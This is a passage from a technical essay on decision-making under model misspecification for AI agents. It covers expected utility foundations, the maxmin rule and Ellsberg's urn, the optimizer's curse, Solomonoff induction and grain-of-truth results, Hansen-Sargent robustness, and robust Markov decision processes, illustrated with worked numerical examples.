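Three mathematical results support expected utility as the general rule. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a set of axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability distribution over the states of the world. An act here assigns a consequence to every state. The axioms require, among other things, that the preferences rank all acts without cycles, and that a person's view of which of two events is likelier does not depend on the size of the prize for betting correctly. The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences unless an event E happens, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences when E happens. People who follow the maxmin rule can violate this principle.

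The argument from sure loss, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that an agent's betting prices protect it from a sure loss exactly when they obey the laws of probability. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out one dollar. If the two prices add up to less than a dollar and the agent will also sell at them, the bookmaker profits by buying both tickets instead. However, the argument assumes that the agent names one price at which it will both buy and sell. An agent that buys rain tickets only below 40 cents and sells them only above 60 cents can decline to trade at any price in between, and no bookmaker can force a sure loss on it this way.

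Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, needs no betting prices. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. For example, a coin has a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, and the agent does not know which. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another has the same terms for tails. A second coin, known to be fair, decides which bet the agent is offered. These are the average gains in cents:

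| Policy | Chance of heads is 40% | Chance of heads is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only the bet on heads | −3 | 8 |
| Accept only the bet on tails | 8 | −3 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Accepting whichever bet is offered dominates refusing both. But a maxmin agent that sees which bet it has been offered before choosing will refuse it, because either bet loses 6 cents on average in its worse state. If it had to choose a policy before the fair coin landed, it would accept, since the worst result of accepting is a gain of 5 cents. It would therefore prefer not to learn how the coin landed.

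Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some prior. The proof plots each policy as a point, with one coordinate for its result in each state. An agent that can choose between policies at random can reach every point on the line segment between any two of these points, so the reachable points form a convex set. A straight line (or a plane, with more states) passes through each undominated point and has the whole set on one side. The slope of this line gives each state a weight of zero or more, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the prior.

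The simplest version of the theorem requires finitely many states, free randomization, and a set of results that is bounded and includes its boundary. With infinitely many states, the class often has to include limits of Bayesian policies, or policies based on weights that do not add up to 1. Conversely, a Bayesian policy is undominated if its prior gives every state nonzero probability.

Being undominated is a weak requirement, since accepting only the bet on heads meets it but loses money if the coin favours tails. None of the three results determines which prior to use. The agent that considered only four wrong values for the bias of a fair coin could satisfy Savage's axioms, avoid sure losses and choose an undominated policy for the states on its list. Savage thought his theory suited "small worlds", in which a person can list the relevant states in advance. The results therefore give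 an agent good reasons to keep its choices consistent, but little protection when the true state is missing from its list.

### Soares's objection to the maxmin rule

Nate Soares, a co-author of the 2014 agenda on error-tolerant agents, has written two essays defending the Bayesian position against the maxmin rule, which appeals to people who see no grounds for choosing a single probability. In the first, he asks whether a Bayesian could have a maxmin agent's preferences. The agent, "Sir Percy", faces the coin and the two bets from the table above and believes that the chance of heads lies between 40% and 60%. He refuses each bet on its own but accepts them together, since the pair costs $1 and always pays $1.10. If Percy simply wants money, no single probability of heads explains these choices, because refusing the first bet makes sense only if the probability is below about 45%, and refusing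 the second only if it is above about 55%.

Soares describes two Bayesians who would nevertheless act like Percy. "Paranoid Perry" believes nature always sets the coin's bias against him after seeing his choice. "Cautious Caul" believes a world exists for every possible bias, and cares only about the copy of himself who faces the worst odds. So an expected utility maximiser can act like Percy if it has a strange belief or strange values.

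His second essay argues that this strangeness counts against the maxmin rule. Suppose one of two tennis players wins 99 matches out of 100 against the other, but Percy doesn't know which. A bookmaker lets him choose a player and offers two dollars of profit for every dollar staked. A Bayesian who thinks each player is equally likely to be the stronger one expects a profit of 50 cents per dollar. Percy assumes that whichever player he picks has a 1% chance of winning, so he expects to lose 97 cents per dollar and refuses. If he thinks the match is already over, and that his probability for either player should be 0 or 1, he will refuse even at odds of a billion to one.

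Soares also argues that the rule fails to make agents cautious. In his Game of Drawers, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. In a version with specific payoffs, measured in utility, drawer B gives 2 in Box 1 and 10 in Box 2. Drawer A loses 1,000 with a probability of 99% in either box, and otherwise gives 99,300 in Box 1 and 99,400 in Box 2, so its expected value is 3 in Box 1 and 4 in Box 2. The maxmin agent compares the drawers by their worst box, 3 for A and 2 for B, and opens drawer A, even though it will almost certainly lose 1,000. A Bayesian who thinks the boxes equally likely values drawer A at 3.5 and drawer B at 6, and opens B.

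Soares thinks an agent's caution belongs in its utilities. He would turn down a package with a slightly higher average payout if he would lose $898 in one case out of a thousand, because that loss would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. An expected utility maximizer that assigns a big enough penalty to ruin will avoid ruin. If an opponent controls part of the world, a Bayesian can learn this and plan for it. For example, if someone flips a coin, looks at it and then offers a bet on heads, the offer is evidence about how the coin landed.

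These examples are not equally strong. Percy could choose his tennis player by flipping a fair coin, which would give him an even chance of winning whichever player is stronger. The maxmin rule would then favour the bet, although he would want to back out once the coin had picked a player. In the Game of Drawers, a Bayesian who knew that he faced Box 1 would also open drawer A, so the game shows that the maxmin rule can lead to reckless choices, but not that expected utility leads to careful ones. And a maxmin agent need not share Perry's beliefs, because it may just want a guarantee.

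Soares's strongest objection to the maxmin rule is that it needs a boundary between the uncertainty about which it assumes the worst and the uncertainty it averages over. If it assumes the worst about all uncertainty, the agent can hardly act, and if it does so for only some, the choice of which part can determine what the agent does. He criticizes maxmin as a general principle for idealized agents, and allows that it can be useful elsewhere.

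### A prior over one's own mistakes

The Bayesian correction is only as good as the agent's beliefs about its own errors. Suppose an agent chooses among 30 options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. It believes the errors in its estimates also have a standard deviation of 1, but the actual figure is 3. The highest estimate averages about 6.5. The agent halves this to 3.2, but the option it chooses is worth only about 0.65 on average.

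The agent could try to learn the prior from the options themselves, as statisticians do with hierarchical models, but in this case that makes things worse. The estimates have a variance of about 10. An agent that attributes only 1 of this to error concludes that the options' true values have a variance of 9, so it shrinks its top estimate by only a tenth, to 5.8. The spread of the estimates alone can't separate real differences from noise. The agent needs repeated measurements or a record of how earlier choices turned out. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. Their method, developed at Meta for online experiments, adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

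The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the size of the errors. In an earlier example, no irrigation schedule was worth more than 10, and a water gauge was accurate for 999 schedules in 1,000 but wildly wrong for the rest. A manager who knows this will ignore any reading above 10 and choose well. Suppose another manager assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a normal prior with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. He will estimate that a schedule with a reading of 5,000 is worth about 4,500, and will choose it over accurately measured schedules even though he has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

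In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew the claim in *Embedded Agency* that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the optimizer's curse, a mild form of Goodhart's law. Without realizability, an agent can keep overestimating even after seeing its estimates come out too high many times. Demski wants agents to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve their estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down. But even a calibrated agent can go wrong in extreme situations that it has rarely met, and heavy optimization leads to such situations. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group of alignment researchers, also raises this problem. The actions that look best are usually ones designers have little data about, so the agent depends on its prior to evaluate them.

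Demski also doubts that averaging over possible values makes an agent hedge. Suppose an agent divides resources between two goals, with a 50.1% probability that only the first matters and a 49.9% probability that only the second does. If each goal's value is proportional to its resources, the agent gives everything to the first, even though the second is almost as likely to matter. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, replied that the result changes if human values suffer steep losses when something important runs out. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, the agent splits them almost equally. If he is right, the correct response to Demski's worry is to tell the agent about those losses, which requires the designers to know about them.

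### Making room for the truth

A Bayesian can respond to misspecification by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which reserves some probability for "something else". This can work well for prediction. Suppose the agent with four wrong values for a fair coin adds a catch-all that treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, which happens to describe a fair coin, and gives it a prior probability of one in a thousand. After about 340 flips, on average, the catch-all becomes more probable than the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 60%.

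To choose an action, the agent must also estimate how good each action would be if the catch-all is true. Suppose the valley system puts 97% on its model being right, 1% on the known failure and 2% on something else. Plan A then beats Plan B unless A is more than 1,420 units worse than B in the unknown case. In the known failure, a flood, A is 1,040 units worse. The choice therefore depends on whether the surprises the system has not thought of are likely to be worse than a flood, and assigning a probability to the catch-all does not settle that.

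*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic agent with a broad prior over environments that allows for rewards as low as −L. The agent can't rule out that an unprecedented event will bring the reward −L from then on, so it has a reason to avoid novelty. It also sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor, and the share of time it does so tends to zero. Its caution comes from expected utility, as Soares recommends, but the designers have to choose L, and the paper's main guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true environment.

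A more ambitious reply is to make the hypothesis space so large that it contains the truth. Solomonoff induction considers every computable way of generating the data and gives more prior weight to those with shorter descriptions. If the shortest program for a hypothesis ν is K(ν) bits long, the overall predictor ξ satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

for every sequence of observations x. A hypothesis with a 100-bit program can therefore never outscore the predictor by more than 100 bits in total, however long the data run. The doubling runs of heads and tails that defeated Laplace's rule come from a very short program, so this predictor would soon learn them.

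AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, plans with such a prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the same prior weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI cannot be built because it is not computable. For the same reason, a world containing a second AIXI may not be among the computable worlds that the first one considers, even though these seemed to form the largest natural hypothesis space.

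The essay *Against strong bayesianism* objects that an ideal like Solomonoff induction is too unlike thinking to guide real agents, since it amounts to simulating every possible universe. One reader replied by comparing the ideal to the Carnot engine, the theoretical limit for heat engines. An engineer who knows the Carnot engine's equations can see where a real engine loses energy, even though the equations themselves don't make a car run better. This is a fair defence of Solomonoff induction as a standard, but it gives no assurance about an agent that falls well short of that standard.

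### Agents that have to predict each other

The problem of failing to consider agents as capable as oneself first arose in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game who update by Bayes' rule and respond optimally will learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium. They assumed that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", which in its simplest form means that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. It is hard to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain over the whole class. For example, if each player considers exactly the computable strategies, one player's best response may be uncomputable, so the others will not have considered it.

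Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, built such a class with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Such self-reference normally leads to contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. If such a program queries whether its chance of outputting 1 exceeds one half, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and its chance equals the threshold. With this class, a Bayesian agent can give positive probability to worlds that contain other equally powerful Bayesian agents.

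Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. Their class of strategies contains all computable strategies and the optimal responses to reasonable priors over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. The strategies are also limit-computable, which means a program can keep improving its approximation but can never determine how close it has come.

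For unknown games, the convergence proof replaces expected utility maximization with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. This matters because in very general environments a Bayesian maximizer may stop exploring too soon and never learn to act optimally, even if its hypotheses include the truth. Wyeth and colleagues also admit that all the players must share one reflective oracle, which they find hard to justify for separate agents.

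Later work extends the oracle construction or borrows the grain-of-truth assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. It uses a reflective oracle to build agents whose hypotheses include all computable universes and still satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents based on language models will approach equilibrium in many repeated games, and supports the result with simulations of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games. But Kang assumes, and does not prove, that a language model's implicit beliefs contain a grain of truth.

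The result most directly relevant to misspecification concerns partial patterns. Suppose that every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule, so no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle still learns the repeating bits. The proof constructs a hybrid hypothesis that follows the pattern where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle keeps this hybrid in the hypothesis space, so the predictor cannot do much worse than it in total. Since their forecasts can differ only on the repeating bits, the predictor must learn to predict those bits. The same argument covers a rule that only keeps each probability within certain bounds.

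Kusum's theorem shows that a Bayesian predictor can sometimes learn the learnable part of a world it cannot fully describe. The theorem covers only prediction, not how an agent should act when the unpredictable part of the world affects its rewards, and it requires the oracle. The grain-of-truth results answer, in principle, the objection that a Bayesian could never consistently reason about its equals, but they do not reduce the practical problem of misspecification for agents that people can build.

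### Error bars for a bounded agent

Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, takes a position between Soares and the advocates of Knightian uncertainty. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a real agent can only approximate each action's expected utility, and each estimate has its own error. Dearnaley agrees with Soares that this makes no difference to a single bet that the agent can only accept or refuse. But when the agent chooses among many options, the optimizer's curse applies, and the agent must know how uncertain each estimate is. In this sense, he argues, a bounded agent does need to treat Knightian uncertainty differently from well-measured risk.

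His rule is to subtract a number of standard deviations from each estimate and pick the option with the highest result. With 40 options, he expects about two errors larger than two standard deviations, one of them on the high side, so he subtracts two. With 200,000 options, he expects about two errors larger than five standard deviations, so he subtracts five. For normal errors, the first count is right, but the second should be only about 0.1. By his own reasoning, the agent should subtract about 4.4 standard deviations in the second case.

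The rule also differs from shrinkage, the Bayesian correction it is meant to approximate. Suppose that, among 40 closely competing options, one has an estimate of 10 with an error of standard deviation 4, and another has an estimate of 5 with an error of standard deviation 1. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 2 and 3, so the agent picks the second. If the true values of such options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, shrinkage gives 8.62 and 4.95, so the first option is actually better by about 3.7 on average. The rule gets this wrong because, unlike shrinkage, it ignores how much the true values vary, and so penalizes a noisy estimate just as heavily when large differences between options are normal.

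With a fixed prior and independent errors, the shrinkage formula does not depend on the number of competitors. Dearnaley is therefore right that an agent must track its error bars, but an agent that knows their size and has a sound prior can use them to correct its estimates and then maximize expected utility as before. Subtracting standard deviations makes more sense as a safeguard for an agent that does not trust its prior. Dearnaley warns that his calculation assumes normal, independent errors, and suggests counting only the options close enough to the top to win. Errors with heavier tails, like those of the broken gauge, would call for a much larger subtraction.

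The same uncertainty can also count in an option's favour. Some search methods add a larger margin to more uncertain estimates, because the agent learns more from trying those options. The valley system could sensibly use this approach to decide which irrigation scheme to survey next, since a wasted survey costs little, but it would be a poor way to decide which scheme to build.

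## The case for guarding against the worst plausible model

Calculating expected utility requires a single probability for every event. In some simple problems, most people make choices that no single probability can explain, and a number of decision theorists consider these choices reasonable. These theorists have developed rules for an agent that takes several probability models seriously and prepares for the worst of them.

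### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, but nobody says how many there are of each. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each bet pays the following amounts in dollars:

| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
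| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most people choose red over black in the first pair of bets, and black or yellow over red or yellow in the second. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, but then red or yellow must also be more likely than black or yellow. No estimate of the number of black balls explains both choices.

The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The first two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do the last two, so under the principle, the yellow outcome should not affect either choice. Without the yellow column, the two pairs of bets are identical.

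People seem to prefer known odds. For example, they tend to choose a bet on red that wins exactly a third of the time over a bet on black that could win anywhere from never to two thirds of the time. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) reports that many people keep this preference even after someone has explained the sure-thing principle to them, though a Bayesian might call it a slip that people would correct on reflection.

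### Why a rational belief need not be one probability

Gilboa and colleagues argue that Savage's axioms are neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. To show that the axioms are not sufficient, they imagine a graduate student who may satisfy every axiom but is deluded. He is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors can't recognise his talent.

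Gilboa and colleagues compare two coins to show that the axioms are not necessary. You have tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and you know nothing about the other. A Bayesian would put the chance of heads at 50% for both, based on evidence for the first coin and only on symmetry for the second. The Bayesian can reply that the two beliefs will respond differently to new tosses. Gilboa and colleagues answer that this moves the difficulty to a larger set of possibilities, which also needs a prior. Any evidence that could help choose that prior should already be part of the description of those possibilities, so no evidence is left for choosing it.

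Most real problems lack the symmetry that justifies giving each side of a coin a 50% chance. A Martian who knew nothing about Earth would not be rational to put the chance of a war there at 50% just because he was ignorant. People on Earth know too much about war to treat it like a coin toss, but too little to calculate its probability from past frequencies. Gilboa and colleagues think it can be more rational in such cases to admit that one has no probability than to invent one.

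They also single out the axiom of completeness, which requires a preference between any two acts but, unlike Savage's other main axioms, doesn't help a person reason from some preferences to others. The economist Truman Bewley dropped it and proposed that an agent should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability distribution in a set. Suppose the valley system gives its river model between a 95% and a 99% chance of being right and treats the stated values as certain. Both irrigation schemes beat Plan C, the pipe repairs, throughout this range. Plan A, the large scheme, beats Plan B, the smaller one, at 99% but loses to it at 95%, so Bewley's rule gives no preference between them.

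This argument is a good reason not to require a single probability, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when the distributions disagree. The system still has to choose whether to build one of the two schemes or neither.

### The maxmin rule

In such cases, an agent following the maxmin rule chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it follows this rule with some credal set. In the valley, A's lowest expected utility is 45 and B's is 59, so the agent builds B.

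In Ellsberg's urn, suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility and the set includes every possible number of black balls. The bet on red is then worth 33.3, black 0, red or yellow 33.3, and black or yellow 66.7. These values match the usual choices. Someone with a narrower set, who is sure that between 27 and 33 of the balls are black, would value the four bets at 33.3, 30, 63.3 and 66.7, and would choose the same way.

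Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom, under which if you prefer one act to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third act in the same proportions. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether you get your chosen bet or a bet on yellow. Mixing black with yellow gives you exactly a one-third chance of winning, because extra black balls mean fewer yellow ones. Mixing red with yellow gives you a chance somewhere between one sixth and one half. Someone who likes known odds may therefore prefer red to black but prefer the black mixture to the red one, which violates independence.

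Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires independence only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, since mixing in a guaranteed outcome cannot hedge against anything. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either act alone.

### Making the worst case pay for itself

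The maxmin rule treats every distribution inside the set as fully admissible and ignores everything outside it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more gradual rule, which draws on control theory. The agent starts with one model q and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution p, but who pays more the further p departs from q. The value of a plan f is

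V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + λ × R(p‖q) }, over all p.

Here R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, and λ is the penalty weight. The opponent wants to make V as small as possible, so the second term discourages large departures. A high λ makes distortion expensive and brings the rule close to ordinary expected utility, while a low λ makes the agent very cautious. The minimum has a simple formula:

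V(f) = −λ × log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)].

In the valley example, Plan A yields 100 if the river model is right and −1000 if it is wrong, and Plan B yields 60 or 40. With 99% confidence in the model and λ = 1000, A's value is

−1000 × log(0.99 × e^(−0.1) + 0.01 × e^1) ≈ 80.

The same calculation gives the other values below, along with the chance of model failure that the opponent would choose for each plan.

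| Penalty weight | Value of A | Imagined chance of failure | Value of B | Imagined chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 89 | 1% | 59.8 | 1% |
| 1000 | 80.2 | 2.9% | 59.8 | 1.0% |
| 100 | −539.6 | 99.8% | 59.8 | 1.2% |

The opponent hardly distorts the model for Plan B, because failure reduces that plan's payoff by only 20 units. Under Plan A the reduction is 1,100 units, so the opponent makes failure almost certain once λ, the penalty on distortion, is low enough. The agent switches from A to B when λ falls below about 486.

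For a single choice like this one, the agent acts exactly like a Bayesian who trusts q and maximises the expected value of −exp(−u/λ), a utility function that weighs large losses very heavily. A Bayesian such as Soares could therefore accept the recommendation and still say that the caution belongs in the utilities. But designers need to know how bad a flood really is under the Bayesian interpretation, and how far the agent should distrust its model under Hansen and Sargent's.

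### When none of the models may be right

An agent can doubt which of its models is right, and it can also doubt that any of them is. The maxmin rule deals with the first doubt, and the penalty deals with the second when there is only one model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine them. Their decision-maker, who might be a government choosing a climate policy, has a set Q of "structured" models, each with some scientific motivation. She also considers "unstructured" models, which have no such motivation and serve only to test how much a decision depends on the structured ones. She values a plan at

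V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + min c(p, q) }, where the first minimum is over all p and the second over all q in Q.

The cost c(p, q) measures how far p lies from q, and it is zero only when they are the same. The opponent can therefore use any structured model for free, but pays to move away from all of them. With a relative-entropy cost, c(p, q) = λ × R(p‖q), the older rules are special cases:

| | Trusts that some listed model is right (λ infinite) | Doubts that any is (λ finite) |
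|---|---|---|
| One model | Expected utility | Hansen and Sargent's rule |
| Several models | Maxmin rule | The full criterion |

The two doubts together can change a decision that neither would change alone. Suppose the valley system's models give its account of the river between a 97% and a 99% chance of being right. Under the maxmin rule, A is worth 67 and B 59.4, so the system builds A. Under Hansen and Sargent's rule, with 99% confidence and a weight of 1000, it also builds A. Under the full criterion with the same weight, A's value drops to about 42 and B's stays near 59, so it builds B. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove in general that the result approaches the maxmin value as the weight rises. At a weight of 10,000, A is worth 65.

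In this example the agent rejects A even though A has the higher expected utility under every model on its list. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that this willingness to go against a ranking shared by every model separates fear of misspecification from ordinary ambiguity. Within their framework, an agent that always follows its models when they agree must be using the maxmin rule. With penalties like relative entropy, the agent still follows its models when they agree about simple bets. If one event is at least as likely as another under every model, the agent is willing to bet on the first rather than the second.

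Their main criterion follows from axioms about two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons that hold under every structured model, after allowing for that model's possible errors, so it may leave some plans unranked. The second governs actual choices, so it must rank every pair of plans. An axiom called caution connects them by requiring the agent to choose a sure outcome over an uncertain plan unless the first ranking favours the plan. Because of this axiom, the agent values each plan under the structured model where it scores lowest, much as the maxmin rule fills the gaps in Bewley's ranking.

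The criterion can fail to protect against possibilities that the agent's models leave out. In its standard form, the opponent incurs an infinite penalty for giving positive probability to an event that has zero probability under a structured model. If every structured model rules out a flood, the agent ignores floods whatever the weight. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping one of their axioms would allow penalties without this property. Even then, the agent needs a list of possible states, so the criterion would not help the conservationist who never imagined that her moth might eat native plants.

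### Robust plans for sequences of actions

In practice, the valley system would make a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it can do next. The usual model is a Markov decision process. In each state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case total reward over that set.

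*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that, for general sets of models, even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large case. The proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem could also quickly decide whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start.

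Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the set is rectangular. As *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains, the opponent can then choose the worst transition probabilities for each state and action separately, whatever he chooses elsewhere. The best worst-case value v(s) of starting in state s satisfies

v(s) = max over a of min over P in P(s,a) of Σ P(s′) × [r(s,a,s′) + γ × v(s′)],

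where P(s,a) is the set of transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. An agent can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove 99% of it. Rectangular sets also avoid the preference reversals over time that other sets can cause.

A slightly weaker assumption also works, in which the opponent chooses separately for each state but jointly for the actions within it. Grand-Clément proves that, among convex sets that include their boundary, only those that satisfy this assumption guarantee, for all rewards and discount factors, a single policy that is best for every probability distribution over starting states.

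Rectangularity can make an agent too pessimistic, because it lets the opponent combine events that can't both happen. Suppose the valley has a northern and a southern reservoir, and this year's storms will flood exactly one of them, causing a loss of 10 units. A rectangular set treats the two floods separately, so it allows both to happen, for a loss of 20. An agent that plans with this set would spend 12 on barriers to protect both reservoirs, although the most it could lose without them is 10.

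The shape of the set of models also determines whether learning is worthwhile. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and another always leads to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent can try one at random and then choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy guarantees an expected total of about 4.3. If the opponent may also choose any probability between these extremes, he can make both actions lead to the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the best guarantee falls to about 2.4.

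Some problems are hard even with a rectangular set. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, proves that a standard algorithm is fast when the set limits either the total or the largest change in the transition probabilities, but also finds hardness results for other ways of measuring the change. Minimising worst-case regret is harder, and *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard even for rectangular sets.

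### What it costs to learn a robust policy

An agent usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data before it can protect itself against errors in them. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) work out how much data this takes when a simulator can generate samples for every state and action. They assume an opponent that can shift up to a share σ of the probability of each transition, and an agent that wants to come within ε of the best worst-case average reward.

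The answer depends on the span H, which measures how much the starting state can affect total reward beyond the long-run average. There is one span for the original model and another for the worst case. If both equal H and the target ε is small compared with σH, the number of samples grows in proportion to

S × A × (H + σH²) / ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Ordinary learning needs only the term with H, so robustness multiplies the data by roughly 1 + σH. With a span of 100 and σ = 5%, that is a factor of six. If the agent can accept a loss larger than σH, it can ignore the opponent, because the best worst-case reward is at most σH below the best ordinary one. Yang and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, so no cleverer algorithm could do much better in the hardest cases.

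Learning without a simulator is harder, because the worst case may lead to states that the agent rarely visits in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT* (2026), study an agent that learns by acting in a single training environment. For sets based on the chi-squared divergence, their algorithm needs about

H⁵ × (1 + σ) × S × A / ε²

samples, where H is now the number of steps in each episode and σ is the size of the set. This too matches a lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. For sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, their guarantee contains the factor exp(2H²), which is already above 10²¹ for five steps. Their lower bound has no such factor, so the true cost may be far smaller.

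Caution can also interfere with learning. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, point out that an agent that stays just as cautious as it learns may never explore enough to find the best policy. Their agent keeps a Bayesian distribution over the transition probabilities. Early on, it judges each action by a low quantile of its estimated value, a figure the true value will probably exceed. It raises the quantile as data accumulate, especially for actions it has rarely tried. Its total regret over T steps grows roughly with the square root of T, so average regret per step tends to zero. However, this result averages over true environments drawn from the agent's own prior, so it assumes realizability.

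These results show that an agent can learn robust policies with a calculable amount of resources, at least in small problems. But Yang et al. and Ghosh et al. take the size of the set of environments as given, and the worst-case value is guaranteed only if that set contains the true environment.

### Choosing the set

The main objection to all these rules is that their recommendations depend on a set or a penalty that somebody has to choose. This is the practical side of Soares's complaint that the maxmin rule must separate the uncertainty it averages over from the uncertainty about which it assumes the worst.

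If the set of models is very wide, the rule stops giving guidance. Suppose the valley system cannot rule out a hidden geological fault that would cause a loss of 1,000 under any plan, including the pipe repairs. If its set contains a model in which this loss is certain, all three plans have a worst case of −1000 and the maxmin rule cannot choose between them. In a robust Markov decision process, an opponent with no limits can send the agent to the worst state after any action. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the agent then ignores the future and takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.

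One way to choose the set is to use statistics. Grand-Clément shows that if a method for building sets from data captures the true transition probabilities 95% of the time, the resulting policy achieves at least its calculated worst case at least 95% of the time. Suppose the river model has held in each of 100 independent seasons. The data rule out a failure rate above about 3% at the 95% confidence level, so A's lowest expected utility is 67 and the system builds A. At the 99% level, the limit rises to about 4.5% and A's lowest value falls to about 50, below B's 59, so the system builds B. The data don't determine which confidence level to use. They also come from past seasons, so they are little guide to next season if someone has built a dam upstream.

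Hansen and Sargent suggested choosing the penalty weight so that the opponent's model would be hard to tell apart from the agent's own with the available data. At a weight of 100, Plan A fails 99.8% of the time in the opponent's model, which a few seasons of records would refute. At a weight of 1000, it fails 2.9% of the time, which the records might not distinguish from 1%. This check is useful, but someone still has to decide how hard the models should be to tell apart, and it also assumes that the future will resemble the past.

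The choice of distance measure can change the decision. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider a penalty that, in cases like this one, values a plan at its expected utility minus the variance of its utility divided by 2λ. It is close to relative entropy for small departures from a model but penalizes large ones much more heavily. With a weight of 300, Plan A is worth 69 under the variance penalty and only 3 under relative entropy, while Plan B stays near 60 under both. The system would therefore build A under the variance penalty and B under relative entropy.

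The theory gives little help with these choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat the list of structured models as part of the problem's description. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, which doesn't help a designer who wants to know what those preferences should be. Gilboa and colleagues made the same complaint about Savage's theory, which doesn't help people who lack a prior to form one.

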